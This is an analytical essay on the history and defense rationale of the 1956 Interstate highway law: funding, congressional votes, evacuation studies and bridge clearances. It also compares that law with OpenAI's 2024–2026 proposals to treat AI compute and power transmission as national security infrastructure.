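# The 1956 Interstate and Defense Highways Act as a precedent for treating AI compute as national security infrastructure

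## The 1956 highway law and the reasons given for it

Companies and officials who want the US government to treat AI data centers as national security infrastructure cite the 1956 Interstate and Defense Highways Act as a precedent, and in 2024 OpenAI proposed a new law modeled on it. They want the government to support compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of this capacity comes from specialized chips in data centers.

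The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 became law on June 29 of that year, when President Dwight D. Eisenhower signed it. The law funded construction of the Interstate System, a national network of limited-access highways, which drivers enter and leave at interchanges. Many people know it as the National Interstate and Defense Highways Act, although its official short title does not contain the word "Defense". That word appears in section 108, where Congress renamed the network. The new name reflected a defense rationale, the argument that a civilian project deserves public support because it serves military needs or protects civilians in war.

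### What the Act provided

The Act set the length of the network at 41,000 miles and authorized federal construction money for fiscal years 1957 through 1969. The yearly sums in section 108, which the National Archives' *National Interstate and Defense Highways Act (1956)* reproduces, add up to $24.8 billion. *Federal Highway Policy Under President Eisenhower, 1955-1956*, a history from the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, puts total federal spending in fiscal year 1956 at $70.6 billion, so the Act's thirteen-year total equaled more than a third of one year's spending.

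The federal government paid 90 percent of the cost, and somewhat more in western states with large areas of untaxed public land. The states built the roads and owned all of them except a bridge near Washington, which the federal government owned. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate Frequently Asked Questions*, a state paid the bills on an approved project and then claimed back the federal share.

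The Act funded the highways by taxing road users. It raised the federal tax on gasoline and diesel from two to three cents a gallon, raised or added taxes on tires and trucks, and credited the revenue to the Highway Trust Fund, a new federal account reserved for highways. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey had suggested modeling the fund on Social Security. Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia, who chaired the Finance Committee and detested borrowing, added a rule that cut the states' allotments whenever the fund would otherwise run short.

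Section 108 declares early completion of the network "essential to the national interest". It then renames the network the "National System of Interstate and Defense Highways" because of its "primary importance to the national defense". Richard Weingroff (2006), in *The Year of the Interstate*, written for the Federal Highway Administration, reads the "national interest" phrase as all the justification that legislators thought they needed, with defense as one part of it. The text supports this reading, since the renaming sentence attaches no money, engineering standard or legal power to the word "Defense", and the next sentence shortens the name to "Interstate System" for the rest of the Act.

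### A network without money

The plan was older than Eisenhower's presidency. In 1938 Congress asked the Bureau of Public Roads, the federal highway agency, whether toll superhighways across the country could pay for themselves. The bureau's chief, Thomas MacDonald, and his colleague Herbert Fairbank answered in a 1939 report, *Toll Roads and Free Roads*, that most of the routes would carry too little traffic to do so. They recommended a toll-free network of about 27,000 miles. A second report, *Interregional Highways*, reached Congress in January 1944 and raised the figure to about 39,000 miles.

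Defense was only one of several purposes of road building in these years. President Franklin Roosevelt saw it as a source of jobs for the unemployed and later for returning soldiers, as Weingroff recounts in *Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956*. MacDonald and Fairbank hoped that urban expressways would revive declining cities.

Congress took up the idea in the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1944, which authorized a "National System of Interstate Highways" of up to 40,000 miles. The routes were to connect the main cities and industrial centers, "serve the national defense", and meet important roads in Canada and Mexico. *Partisanship and Permanence (2022)*, a history of the congressional fight over the system, describes the 1956 change as moving the defense purpose from the law's description to its title.

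The 1944 law provided no money to build the network. Congress first set aside funds for it in 1952, a token $25 million a year, and raised this to $175 million a year in 1954. When Eisenhower took office in January 1953, the states had improved about 6,500 miles, and the bureau judged only 24 percent of the system adequate for the traffic it already carried. Weingroff lists the Korean War, which might have made the case for defense highways urgent, among the causes of delay, because it turned the highway program toward immediate military needs.

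### Eisenhower's reasons

Two experiences had shaped Eisenhower's views on roads. In 1919, as a young officer, he joined an army convoy that took 62 days to drive from Washington to San Francisco. During the Second World War he saw the German autobahns, and he later said they had shown him the wisdom of "broader ribbons across the land". These military experiences help to explain why popular accounts give the Interstate System a military origin.

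Eisenhower's first instruction on the subject as president, though, concerned growth. In a memorandum of February 4, 1953, which the Eno Center for Transportation reprints in its history of the program's beginnings, he wrote that cities still followed patterns from fifty years earlier and that "our road systems do not keep pace with the need". The passage mentions population and cars but does not mention an enemy.

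The public campaign began on July 12, 1954, when Vice President Richard Nixon read Eisenhower's message to a conference of state governors. It called for $50 billion of highway spending over ten years, on top of existing programs, and gave five reasons, which Weingroff sets out in *Original Intent*:

- Safety: accidents killed nearly 40,000 people a year and injured 1.3 million.
- Congestion: detours and traffic jams wasted billions of hours.
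- Courts: lawsuits over traffic clogged them.
- Economy: poor roads made it expensive to move goods.
- Defense: the roads had "appalling inadequacies to meet the demands of catastrophe or defense" in an atomic war.

According to *Partisanship and Permanence*, Nixon also argued for the program in Cold War terms, presenting a national highway system as an advertisement for the American form of government and an answer to communist subversion. This argument differed from the fifth reason on the list because it concerned prestige and economic growth and would have applied to almost any large, successful project.

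Seven months later, Eisenhower (1955) gave a shorter list of four reasons in *Special Message to the Congress Regarding a National Highway Program*. The first was deaths and injuries, and the second was the cost of driving on bad roads, which he put at more than $5 billion a year. The third was the danger that traffic would trap people and troops during an atomic attack, and the fourth was the expected growth in traffic.

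The report of the Clay Committee accompanied the message. The committee, an advisory group under retired General Lucius D. Clay, had drawn up the highway plan. Its members were the head of a construction company, a banker, a maker of heavy equipment and the president of the truck drivers' union. The report dealt mainly with traffic, the wear on old roads, safety and the needs of a growing economy. But it also called civil defense, the protection of civilians from attack, "of utmost importance" for the Interstate System, because cities might have to be evacuated.

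Eisenhower had another motive that he did not publicize. His biographer Stephen Ambrose, whom Weingroff quotes, reports that he meant to speed up or slow down highway spending according to the state of the economy, to "flatten out the peaks and valleys in unemployment". In November 1955 Eisenhower told his commerce secretary to plan for this use. His economic adviser Gabriel Hauge later called it "the fundamental purpose of the plan in the initial instance". Hauge was probably overstating, since Eisenhower had written to him about growth and traffic in a 1953 memorandum. Still, his remark suggests that the public list of reasons was incomplete.

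### Defeat in 1955, passage in 1956

Hardly anyone in Congress opposed the highways, but members disagreed over how to pay for them. The Clay Committee made an unpopular proposal for a Federal Highway Corporation that would sell about $20 billion of bonds, spend the proceeds within ten years, and repay investors over roughly three decades from existing fuel taxes. The plan would not raise any tax, and the bonds would not count as part of the national debt.

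Byrd calculated that interest would total $11.5 billion, or 55 cents for every dollar borrowed, and that the repayments would use up fuel-tax revenue until 1987. He also objected to the bookkeeping and told the Senate that "we cannot avoid financial responsibility by legerdemain". The Comptroller General, the government's chief auditor, agreed that the arrangement would hide part of the public debt. On May 25, 1955, the Senate rejected the plan by 60 votes to 31. It then passed a smaller program proposed by Senator Albert Gore Sr. of Tennessee. Gore's program named no source of revenue because the Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House.

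Representative George Fallon of Baltimore, a Democrat who chaired the House roads subcommittee, wrote his own bill and introduced it on June 28, 1955. It was the first to carry the name "National System of Interstate and Defense Highways". His committee justified the new name by the system's "national defense significance", as Weingroff records in *Kill The Bill*. The bill dropped the bonds and raised taxes instead, most steeply on trucks. As first introduced, it would have raised the tax on the largest truck tires from 5 to 15 cents a pound.

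Nearly 500 truckers came to Washington to oppose the taxes. Their association parked a trailer outside the Capitol with 3,212 real dollar bills stuck to its sides to represent the taxes on a big truck. Members of Congress reported receiving about 100,000 telegrams. Fallon's committee softened the taxes, and the House leadership expected to win the vote.

On July 27 the House voted down the president's plan, 221 to 193, largely on party lines. It then voted down Fallon's bill, 292 to 123, with 128 Democrats voting against their own leadership. John McCormack, the second-ranking Democrat in the House, said, "Everybody wants a road bill but nobody wants to pay for it." The next day Eisenhower appealed to Congress to reconsider for the good of the people, the economy and "our defense". Congress adjourned a few days later without taking the matter up again.

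Over the winter the administration gave up on bonds, and highway officials, members of Congress and the industries that had opposed Fallon's bill agreed on how to divide the costs. Representative Hale Boggs of Louisiana drafted the new taxes. They raised the diesel and gasoline taxes by the same one cent and the truck tire tax to only 8 cents a pound. A new trust fund reserved the money for roads, which reassured drivers and truckers. The new bill also favored urban areas in dividing the money, and the Bureau of Public Roads had given every member of Congress a book of maps showing where the urban routes would run. The House passed the bill 388 to 19 on April 27, 1956. The Senate approved the final version 89 to 1 in June, with Russell Long of Louisiana casting the only vote against it because he objected to the tax increase.

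| | President's plan, July 1955 | Fallon's bill, July 1955 | Fallon and Boggs bill, April 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the network | Interstate Highways | Interstate and Defense Highways | Interstate and Defense Highways |
| Federal money for it | $25 billion over 10 years | $24 billion over 12 years | $24.8 billion over 13 years |
| Source of the money | Bonds, repaid from existing fuel taxes | Higher taxes, weighted toward trucks | Higher taxes, easier on trucks, paid into a trust fund |
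| House vote | 193 to 221 | 123 to 292 | 388 to 19 |

### How much the defense argument did

The bill that lost most heavily in 1955 was already a tax bill, with about the same spending and roughly the same total of new taxes as the one that passed nine months later. The votes therefore do not fit the short version of this history, in which Congress refused to borrow for the highways in 1955 and agreed to tax for them in 1956. The 1955 bill was also already called a "Defense" bill, so neither the name nor the argument behind it can explain why support rose by 265 members between the two votes.

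The Eno Center for Transportation attributes the turnaround to the lighter burden on truckers, the better terms for cities and the trust fund. Decades later, Frank Turner, a Bureau of Public Roads official who had helped Fallon write the 1955 bill, said he believed that the House's tax-writing committee, Ways and Means, had quietly killed that bill because Fallon's committee had intruded on its jurisdiction. According to the Eno history, this is hard to reconcile with the roll call, in which twelve of the fifteen Democrats on Ways and Means voted for the bill. The jurisdictional dispute may still have lost the bill some votes, since one member of Fallon's own subcommittee said it was why he voted no. Under either explanation, the outcome depended on who would pay for the highways or who would write the tax.

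This comparison does not show that the defense rationale was unimportant. Safety, congestion and economic growth were also constant between the two votes, and nobody would conclude that they were irrelevant. Weingroff writes that "no one questioned the need" for the system in 1955. The defense rationale may well have helped build that agreement before any bill reached the floor, an effect that a roll call on financing cannot measure.

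Those who give defense more weight have better evidence than the law's name. The Eisenhower Presidential Library states that he considered the new highways essential to a strong national defense, and he made a military case for them in private as well as in speeches. When he invited Democratic committee members to the White House in February 1955, he told them how fast supplies and troops had moved on the autobahns. The 90 percent federal share also offers some support. According to the Federal Highway Administration, Congress kept it as a mark of the system's importance to national goals, which included defense. But the figure was originally chosen because the governors refused to pay more than they were already paying, and a 90 percent federal share let them avoid doing so.

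The defense rationale did not change how the network was financed, though it offered a reason to charge the whole country for the network if it protected the whole country. The highway industries made a similar argument in 1955, saying that road users alone should not have to pay for something that benefits everyone. The Treasury would not divert general tax revenue, and Congress charged the road users.

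The strongest documentary evidence for the other side predates the public campaign. In 1953 the Bureau of Public Roads drew up "A Plan for National Highways for Peace or Defense", under which the federal government would pay the entire cost. By June 1954 Eisenhower's Council of Economic Advisers had a draft bill for a National Defense Highway Corporation, which would have sold up to $45 billion of bonds to build "national defense" toll roads. The Eno Center for Transportation found both documents among the papers of the White House aide for public works. Officials were therefore using a defense label a year or more before Fallon did, though it is hard to tell from the drafts whether they thought of the roads as a military project or expected the label to help sell the bonds. The Clay Committee, which proposed its own bond-selling body half a year later, did not use the label.

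## How far defense needs shaped the roads

Even if the word "Defense" changed few votes in Congress, defense needs could still have influenced the officials and engineers who built the network. That influence would show in whether people could have evacuated a city under attack by road, how much clearance the bridges had, which routes officials chose and whose budget paid for the roads.

### Evacuating the cities

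Evacuation was the most specific defense claim made for the Interstate System. The Clay Committee, quoted by Weingroff, wrote that under federal policy "at least 70 million people" would have to leave target areas if an attack came or seemed imminent. It called the whole 40,000-mile network, with its urban connections, "vital as a civil-defense measure". City governments also used the argument. Mayor Ben West of Nashville presented senators with the American Municipal Association's statement that relying on existing roads would cause "millions of additional casualties" and that evacuation routes were as much a federal responsibility as a local one.

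On March 11, 1955, the day Clay testified before the Senate's public works committee, three governors met Mayor Robert Wagner to discuss evacuating New York City before a hydrogen bomb attack. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Civil Defense, 1955*, the mayor's civil defense committee estimated that trains, subways and ferries could take 1 million people out of the worst danger zones in an hour. Another 4 million would have to leave on 200 outbound road lanes. In heavy congestion those lanes might carry only 1 million, and the other 3 million would have to walk.

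The estimate implies 5,000 people per lane per hour. At that rate, moving all 4 million in one hour would have taken 800 lanes, 600 more than New York had. A four-lane highway has two lanes in each direction, so the city would have needed 300 new highways, or 150 if the police had used all four lanes for outbound traffic. The number would have been somewhat lower because limited-access highways carry more traffic per lane than ordinary streets. Earlier warning would have helped far more, since the existing 200 lanes could have moved everyone in four hours at the same rate.

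Senator Pat McNamara of Michigan doubted that frightened drivers could escape by highway. He told Clay that when one car crashes on a freeway in normal traffic, ten cars pile up. He could not picture such a road "lasting for 10 minutes as a means of escape" and said he would take the alleys instead. Lane counts don't account for crashes, which can trap everyone behind them on a road with few exits.

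That same day, the federal civil defense chief, Val Peterson, told another group of senators that evacuation was the only practical solution. But he also advised every citizen to build an underground shelter "right now", because he expected long-range missiles to eventually leave people little to do except "dig and pray".

On June 15, 1955, Peterson's agency held a national drill called Operation Alert in 55 mainland cities and six in the territories. Few of them moved many people:

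- Denver sent about 2,400 people to the mountains.
- Houston cleared 275 blocks of its downtown.
- In Washington 15,000 government workers left, and Eisenhower's motorcade met only light traffic on its way out.
- In Philadelphia, which had no advance notice, most drivers kept going when the sirens sounded.
- In New York most people went indoors for about ten minutes.
- In Peoria, Illinois, civil defense officials refused to take part.

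The drill put too few cars on the roads to test their capacity. It did show that officials would struggle to get the public to practice, which a real evacuation would have depended on.

A more careful test came six months after the Act in *Effectiveness of Some Civil Defense Actions in Protecting Urban Populations* (1956), a study by the Operations Research Office, which Johns Hopkins University ran for the Army. The study counted the traffic lanes leading out of six cities. It assumed that every vehicle would start moving as soon as the warning came, that each lane would carry 1,000 vehicles an hour, and that each vehicle would hold five people.

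These assumptions give 5,000 people per lane per hour, the same as in New York. The New York committee expected that rate amid confusion, but the Army's researchers treated their result as the best a city could do. They listed delays that would make it worse: about 12 minutes to spread the warning, at least 11 to empty a large office building, 20 or more to clear a parking lot, and an unknown time for parents to find their children.

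| City | Residents | Hours needed to empty it | Hours of warning expected in 1956 | Hours of warning expected in 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2,200,000 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Dayton | 350,000 | 3.3 | 1.5–2.0 | 2.5–4.0 |
| Milwaukee | 800,000 | 6.7 | 1.0–2.0 | 2.5–4.0 |
| St. Louis | 1,400,000 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.5–4.0 |
| San Francisco Bay area | 2,000,000 | more than 11 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Washington | 1,700,000 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

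The researchers concluded that only Dayton could finish evacuating before bombers arrived. But Dayton needed 3.3 hours, and the Operations Research Office expected it to have at most two hours of warning in 1956. It could evacuate in time only with the longer warnings that new radar lines might provide by 1958 or 1959. No city could evacuate in the perhaps 15 minutes of warning before a ballistic missile hit.

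Civil defense planners had suggested that the new highway program would solve the problem, but the researchers pointed out that the Interstate System would connect major cities and was "not a system of radial routes" leading from crowded centers into the countryside. They cited an estimate of $10 billion for roads that could take everyone in the 23 largest target areas at least 15 miles out. That was about two-fifths of what Congress had just authorized for the entire Interstate System.

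Such roads would also have come too late. Congress and then the states would have had to pass new laws, and each section would have taken at least three years to build. By then, the Soviet Union might well have had missiles. The Interstate System itself took far longer to build. In 1971, 15 years after the Act, Federal Highway Administrator Frank Turner wrote in *The Military Engineer* that about 32,000 miles were open.

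More lanes would have let more people escape the blast, even if a city could not empty completely. For Milwaukee and St. Louis, the researchers calculated that evacuation with the 1959 warning times would save more lives than underground shelters if the bombs fell close to their targets and fallout was ignored. Shelters did better against inaccurate bombing, and fallout reduced or removed the advantage of evacuation. In a widespread attack, fallout could kill every evacuee, even those from a city that the enemy had missed. The researchers recommended that the Army support shelters.

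Eisenhower's view of the urban sections also suggests that evacuation was not a main aim of the design. In 1959 he learned, or was reminded, that the network included expressways inside cities, and he asked retired General John Bragdon to review the program. Bragdon wanted to keep only the urban roads that carried traffic between cities. At a meeting in April 1960 Eisenhower said the other urban sections were contrary to his views, but he felt unable to remove them because Congress had maps of them when it passed the Act.

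The Federal Highway Administration states that Eisenhower had not known about the urban Interstate sections. This is hard to reconcile with his 1955 message to Congress, which listed $11 billion for them. Either way, he wanted fewer expressways in cities, though he would have had reason to want more if he had thought of the system mainly as a way to evacuate them.

### The height of the bridges

Evacuation plans and ordinary traffic both required more lanes, so the lanes that states built are little evidence of which mattered. Vertical clearance, the distance from the road surface to the underside of a bridge above it, is better evidence because military and civilian clearance needs came to differ.

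In July 1956, a few weeks after the Act became law, state highway officials and the Bureau of Public Roads set the minimum vertical clearance at 14 feet. This was enough for civilian trucks, and the Defense Department had said in 1949 and 1955 that it was adequate for most military vehicles.

The department changed its position after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and asked for 17 feet of clearance so that it could move larger equipment by road. This included the Atlas, an intercontinental ballistic missile that would not fit on the railways. The two agencies argued over the request until January 1960, when they settled on 16 feet. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Right of Passage*, the new minimum applied to every rural section but to only one route in each city. States could choose whichever route was cheapest to adapt, "even though that single route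 is indirect".

States had to revise every project still being designed or built. In Michigan, workers used hydraulic jacks to raise a partly built bridge over Interstate 94 from 14 feet 6 inches to 16 feet 3 inches, which cost an additional $18,000.

The 1960 decision did not settle what to do about finished bridges. A 1967 survey found some 2,650 Interstate overpasses with less than 16 feet of clearance. In 1969 the highway agency, the state highway officials and the Army's transport command agreed that raising them all would be uneconomical. They chose a priority network of 26,000 miles that served about 95 percent of the major military installations and had only 350 low bridges. Even on this network, states were to raise a bridge only when a clear need arose or when they were rebuilding it anyway. States could leave the other 2,300 or so until they had other work to do at the site.

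The military still has a say in bridge heights. The Federal Highway Administration's *Vertical Clearance, Interstate System Coordination of Design Exceptions* (1997) instructed highway officials to consult the military's transport command before approving any exception to the 16-foot rule. If the command did not answer within ten working days, officials could assume it had no concerns.

Some field offices then asked whether the military still wanted the clearance. Rentz (1999), a senior official at the agency, replied in a memorandum that it did, because nobody knew how large future equipment would be. He added that the command had accepted exceptions at a number of locations, such as where a parallel road was high enough or the extra cost was not practical.

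The dispute shows that the military could change a national standard after construction had begun, and the two extra feet of clearance are probably the clearest physical effect of defense needs on the Interstate System. But the Secretary of Commerce, a civilian, approved the change, and the military got a foot less than it had asked for. Cost then limited how far the states applied the rule. The original 14-foot standard matched the Defense Department's own advice, so the low bridges do not prove that highway engineers ignored the military.

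According to the Federal Highway Administration, no law, regulation or policy ever required one mile in five of the Interstate System to be straight so that aircraft could land on it, despite the well-known claim.

### Choosing the routes

The Army began advising on national routes more than thirty years before the 1956 Act. In 1922, at the request of the Bureau of Public Roads, the War Department produced a map of the roads that would matter in a war, signed by General John Pershing. Some accounts say the map covered 78,000 miles, while the National Museum of the United States Army's *National Highway System* gives 200,000. The museum notes that Interstate drivers would recognize many of the routes. This resemblance is weak evidence of military design, because even the lower figure is almost twice the length of the Interstate System, and a network that large would include most of the main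 roads between large cities.

The consultations continued as the idea of a national network took shape. When MacDonald and Fairbank drew up tentative routes for their 1939 report, they relied on state traffic surveys and consultation with the War Department, according to the Federal Highway Administration. In 1941, a defense survey ordered by Roosevelt identified 78,800 miles of strategic roads connecting military sites and centers of defense industry. In 1944, *Interregional Highways* proposed a network that mostly followed highways already receiving federal aid.

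In August 1947 the Federal Works Administrator approved the first 37,700 miles of the Interstate System on MacDonald's recommendation. The following year, Congress asked for the military's suggestions on the network. President Harry Truman (1949) sent lawmakers the resulting report with a statement of the armed forces' views attached. According to Turner, the armed forces wanted a relatively small, connected system built to the highest standards. Congress made this formal request after officials had approved most of the routes, but given the earlier consultations, the network probably did not conflict with military wishes. Although the Operations Research Office had doubts about evacuation, it opposed replacing the intercity routes with radial ones. It argued that the military had helped select the intercity routes and that cities would need them to send each other aid after an attack.

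The War Department wanted much the same roads as civilians did, so the two sides had little to argue about. According to the Federal Highway Administration's summary, the department held from the early 1920s that a network adequate for civilian needs would also serve defense, with some additional links to bases and military plants. Military needs alone could not have justified the expense.

Fairbank (1941) gave the reasoning behind this position in *Military Highways*, a talk delivered ten months before the United States entered the Second World War. Fairbank explained that the Army deliberately kept most of its vehicles lighter and smaller than commercial trucks. Even the planned 55-ton tank could cross ordinary bridges if it drove slowly and kept its distance from other tanks. He expected the enormous traffic in materials and goods for factories to strain the roads more than troops would.

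Many people were then writing to the government to demand American autobahns for defense. Fairbank thought a few transcontinental superhighways would be of "doubtful strategic value" even if the country faced fighting on its own soil. He argued that an army would be safer with many moderately good roads, because an enemy could more easily block a few conspicuous ones. He believed the Germans had built the autobahns mainly to create jobs, attract tourists and support a car industry. He also noticed that the letter writers tended to propose defense highways through or near their home towns.

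Fairbank was discussing what to build in an emergency, before anyone had an atomic bomb, so his remarks do not settle what the country needed in 1956. But he was one of the Interstate System's main designers and had helped write the 1939 plan from which it grew. He favored the network in peacetime but doubted that highways of this type were what the military needed most.

### Who paid, and what the military gained

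Turner describes the Highway Trust Fund, which collected taxes from road users, as the only source of the federal share of the cost of building the Interstate System. The states paid the rest, and no defense budget contributed. Road users therefore presumably paid most of the cost of the higher bridges the military had requested.

The government had a separate program to pay for roads that mainly served the military. Defense agencies transferred money to the highway agency to improve access roads to bases and other defense sites. At the Defense Department's request, the Bureau of Public Roads also handled construction of 1,070 miles of temporary roads for building Atlas, Titan and Minuteman missile sites. Permanent improvements to another 3,700 miles served the sites once they were operating.

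Fairbank had explained the principle behind such programs in 1941, when nearly 300 military reservations needed better access roads at an estimated cost of $220 million. He reported general agreement that the federal government was responsible for these roads because their traffic was predominantly military. His agency recommended that the federal government pay the whole cost of improving them, including the land. Charging road users for the Interstate System is consistent with this principle, because Congress expected its users to be mostly civilians.

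The armed forces nevertheless gained a great deal from the finished roads. The Defense Department later helped define a Strategic Highway Network, the roads it relies on to move people and equipment in peace and war. It selected them based on its own requirements, including those for oversize and overweight loads. By 1997, according to the Federal Highway Administration, this network covered about 60,000 miles, and Interstates made up almost three-quarters of the part in the continental United States. Planners chose these roads long after the states had built most of them, so the overlap does little to explain why the Interstates run where they do. It does support the War Department's old prediction that good civilian roads would meet most military needs.

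Turner also claimed broader defense benefits for the highways. He wrote that almost 4 million people worked in defense-related industries in 1971, and that most of them depended on motor vehicles to get to work. He counted the highways' contribution to economic growth as a defense benefit too, arguing that a country's military strength depends largely on the health of its economy. The connection is real, but by the same reasoning almost anything that helps the economy grow would be a defense asset.

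## OpenAI's proposal for a law on the 1956 model

Turner's idea that economic growth is itself a defense asset reappeared in November 2024, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked the federal government to help build infrastructure for AI. In a short blueprint, OpenAI (2024) described the work as both a chance to "reindustrialize the US" and a "national security imperative". One of the blueprint's five proposals was a new law modeled on the 1956 Act.

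### Power lines as the new highways

OpenAI proposed a National Transmission Highway Act "as ambitious as" the 1956 act. The program would have authority and funding to build power lines, fiber and wireless data connections, and pipelines for natural gas and other fuels. OpenAI blamed transmission delays on slow planning, permitting and payment. One gigawatt can power a small city, and OpenAI cited estimates that roughly 700 gigawatts of solar power, 400 of energy storage and more than 200 of wind were stuck in backlogs.

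The proposed act did not cover data centers. Under a separate proposal for "AI Economic Zones", states and the federal government would speed up permits for AI infrastructure, which companies would continue to build. States that subsidized a project could require a share of the new compute for their public universities. OpenAI was therefore comparing the highways to shared wires, fiber and pipes, not to the private data centers. The comparison is reasonable, since the 1956 Act paid for roads but not for the trucks that used them.

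Like long roads, long power lines also need the cooperation of every state they cross. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, later gave the White House science office the example of the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line in the Midwest, which took 13 years to complete.

However, the shared network is a small part of what AI companies pay for. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion. Chips and other computing equipment account for $5.6 billion and the building for $2.2 billion. Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection cost about $0.4 billion, or 5 percent of the total. New power plants and long-distance lines would raise that share, but a transmission act would still leave most of the cost of compute with private investors.

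OpenAI asked for government "backstops" to encourage private investment in expensive energy projects. The government would commit to buying the energy or reduce lenders' risk in other ways. These privately funded projects would "serve the public as strategic national assets", but the blueprint did not explain the legal consequences of this status.

The backstops resemble the bond plan that Congress rejected in 1955 more than the tax law it passed in 1956, because a promise to buy power or cover a loan can also cost little at first and much more later. OpenAI did not name a tax, user fee or total amount for either the backstops or the transmission act.

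### The argument from China

The blueprint's security case rested on competition with China, which OpenAI described as determined to lead in AI by 2030. According to OpenAI, China had built as much nuclear power capacity in ten years as the United States had in forty. OpenAI also said that an estimated $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects, and that whatever the United States failed to attract would go to projects backed by China.

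OpenAI argued that infrastructure would keep the country ahead of a rival. That is closer to Nixon's case for highways as an advertisement for the American system than to the argument about evacuation. It is also harder to test, because the Army's researchers could check the evacuation argument by counting lanes.

The energy figures are solid enough to support part of the case. Lehane's letter reported that China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51. But this comparison covers all uses of electricity and does not show that the government should bear the risk of building more. The $175 billion even counts somewhat against the backstops, because it suggests that investors were already looking for projects. OpenAI answered in its next blueprint that private markets alone "may not be enough" for the amount of infrastructure needed.

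### What became of the proposal

The National Transmission Highway Act does not appear to have become a bill. Two months after OpenAI proposed it, the company's *AI in America* (2025) called for a "National AI Infrastructure Highway" to connect regional power and communication grids. It also called for much higher federal spending on transmission and repeated the request for backstops, but dropped the reference to the 1956 law.

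In the new document, OpenAI instead used road history to argue that federal AI rules should override state ones. It contrasted Britain, where an 1865 law required someone to walk ahead of each car with a flag, with the United States, where the federal government supported a national highway system rather than a "state-by-state" one. The Interstate System is a poor precedent for overriding state rules, because the states owned the roads and helped set the standards.

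Salvaggio (2025), in *The Ugliest Thing San Francisco Ever Built*, objected that OpenAI used the highway metaphor to convey speed and scale but drew no lesson from actual highways. He also thought the metaphor cast the public and outside developers as the drivers and OpenAI as merely the road builder. The document supports that reading, since OpenAI describes developers and users as "the ones behind the wheel" and wants users to be responsible for the effects of how they use AI.

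In May 2025, OpenAI's response to the Department of Energy (OpenAI, 2025) still mentioned the interstates, but only in a list of great American projects. OpenAI was starting to base its requests on other precedents. In June, its *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) suggested an "American AI Leadership Reserve" that would secure compute through long-term contracts, modeled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil.

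In September, OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) asked for federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy chips made in the United States. It also proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to give AI projects priority for scarce equipment such as gas turbines and transformers. It cited railroads, electricity and broadband as precedents. In a letter the next month, Lehane set a target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year and asked Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. For transmission lines, he recommended existing loan and grant programs and wider powers for the federal energy regulator, but did not call for a new highway-style act.

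In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a business conference that the government could help attract investment in AI infrastructure by guaranteeing loans, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. After a public backlash, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for private data centers, CIOL (2025) reported.

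That is hard to reconcile with the September document, unless its loan guarantees were meant only to help chip factories. The document gave that as one purpose, but it also listed cheaper borrowing for AI companies that buy chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, so a guarantee on chips would cover much of what a guarantee on data centers would.

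OpenAI returned to the subject in April 2026 with a set of policy ideas that included faster development of the electrical grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). In May, Lehane (2026) wrote to the leaders of Congress about "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical staff that the government could use for national security. He again compared it to the petroleum reserve. This request is narrower than a national network and more clearly military, since the government itself would use the capacity.

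Members of Congress have taken up parts of OpenAI's agenda but have not created an AI program modeled on the 1956 act. A House bill of November 2025 would amend the Defense Production Act to speed up AI infrastructure as "priority national defense projects", according to AIP's *Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act of 2025* (2025). The bill covers large data centers, power plants and transmission, and Congress.wiki (2025) lists no progress after its introduction. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes three other federal efforts to run power lines, fiber and water pipelines along existing roads and railways. One of them is a bill for a federal study of the idea.

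### The information superhighway

Lehane had also likened the 2024 blueprint to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Smart Cities Dive reported. That law opened telephone and cable markets to more competition and left companies to build the networks, which makes it a very different model from the 1956 Act. It was also part of an earlier attempt to apply the highway comparison to computing.

In the early 1990s Al Gore, as a senator and then as vice president, promoted a national computer network as an "information superhighway". His father, Albert Gore Sr., had sponsored the highway bill that the Senate passed in 1955. The younger Gore sponsored the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991, which supported research computing and a fast network for universities and laboratories. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency, was already paying for a backbone network that connected universities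 across the country.

As vice president, Gore wanted private companies to build and own the rest of the network, and in 1995 the National Science Foundation shut down its backbone and left the traffic to commercial carriers. Telephone and cable companies then laid most of the fiber, much of it with borrowed money. Telecommunications firms owed about $1 trillion by the time the boom collapsed, and 23 of them went bankrupt. In September 2025 OpenAI itself counted the internet's fiber among the networks that grew out of public demand and market investment.

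The superhighway was thus named after the interstates but not financed like them. Private investors bore most of the losses, and later owners could still use the fiber. A similar collapse in AI would leave less usable infrastructure because AI chips, as Van Nieuwerburgh points out, become obsolete much faster than traditional collateral such as aircraft.

### Who pays, who owns and who may use it

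The 1956 Act settled who would pay for the roads and who would own them. OpenAI's proposal mostly left these questions open for the transmission network, while the data centers are already privately funded and owned.

| | Interstate System | OpenAI's proposed transmission network | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Road users, through federal taxes, and the states | The federal government, from an unnamed source | Technology companies and outside investors |
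| Who owns it | The states | Not specified | Technology companies, developers and investment funds |
| Who may use it | Any driver, mostly without tolls | Not specified, though the grid would be "AI-optimized" | The owners, their tenants and paying customers |
| Who sets the standards | State highway officials and the Bureau of Public Roads | Not specified | Mainly the owners and tenants, within public regulations |

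The largest difference between the interstates and AI compute is access. Trucking companies could use the roads on the same terms as their competitors, whereas a start-up that needs compute has to rent it, often from a company that also sells AI. OpenAI's suggestion to reserve capacity for public universities would open a small part of the system. The January 2025 version of the proposal went further than the first by requiring AI companies to provide "meaningful amounts" of compute, but OpenAI did not specify how much.

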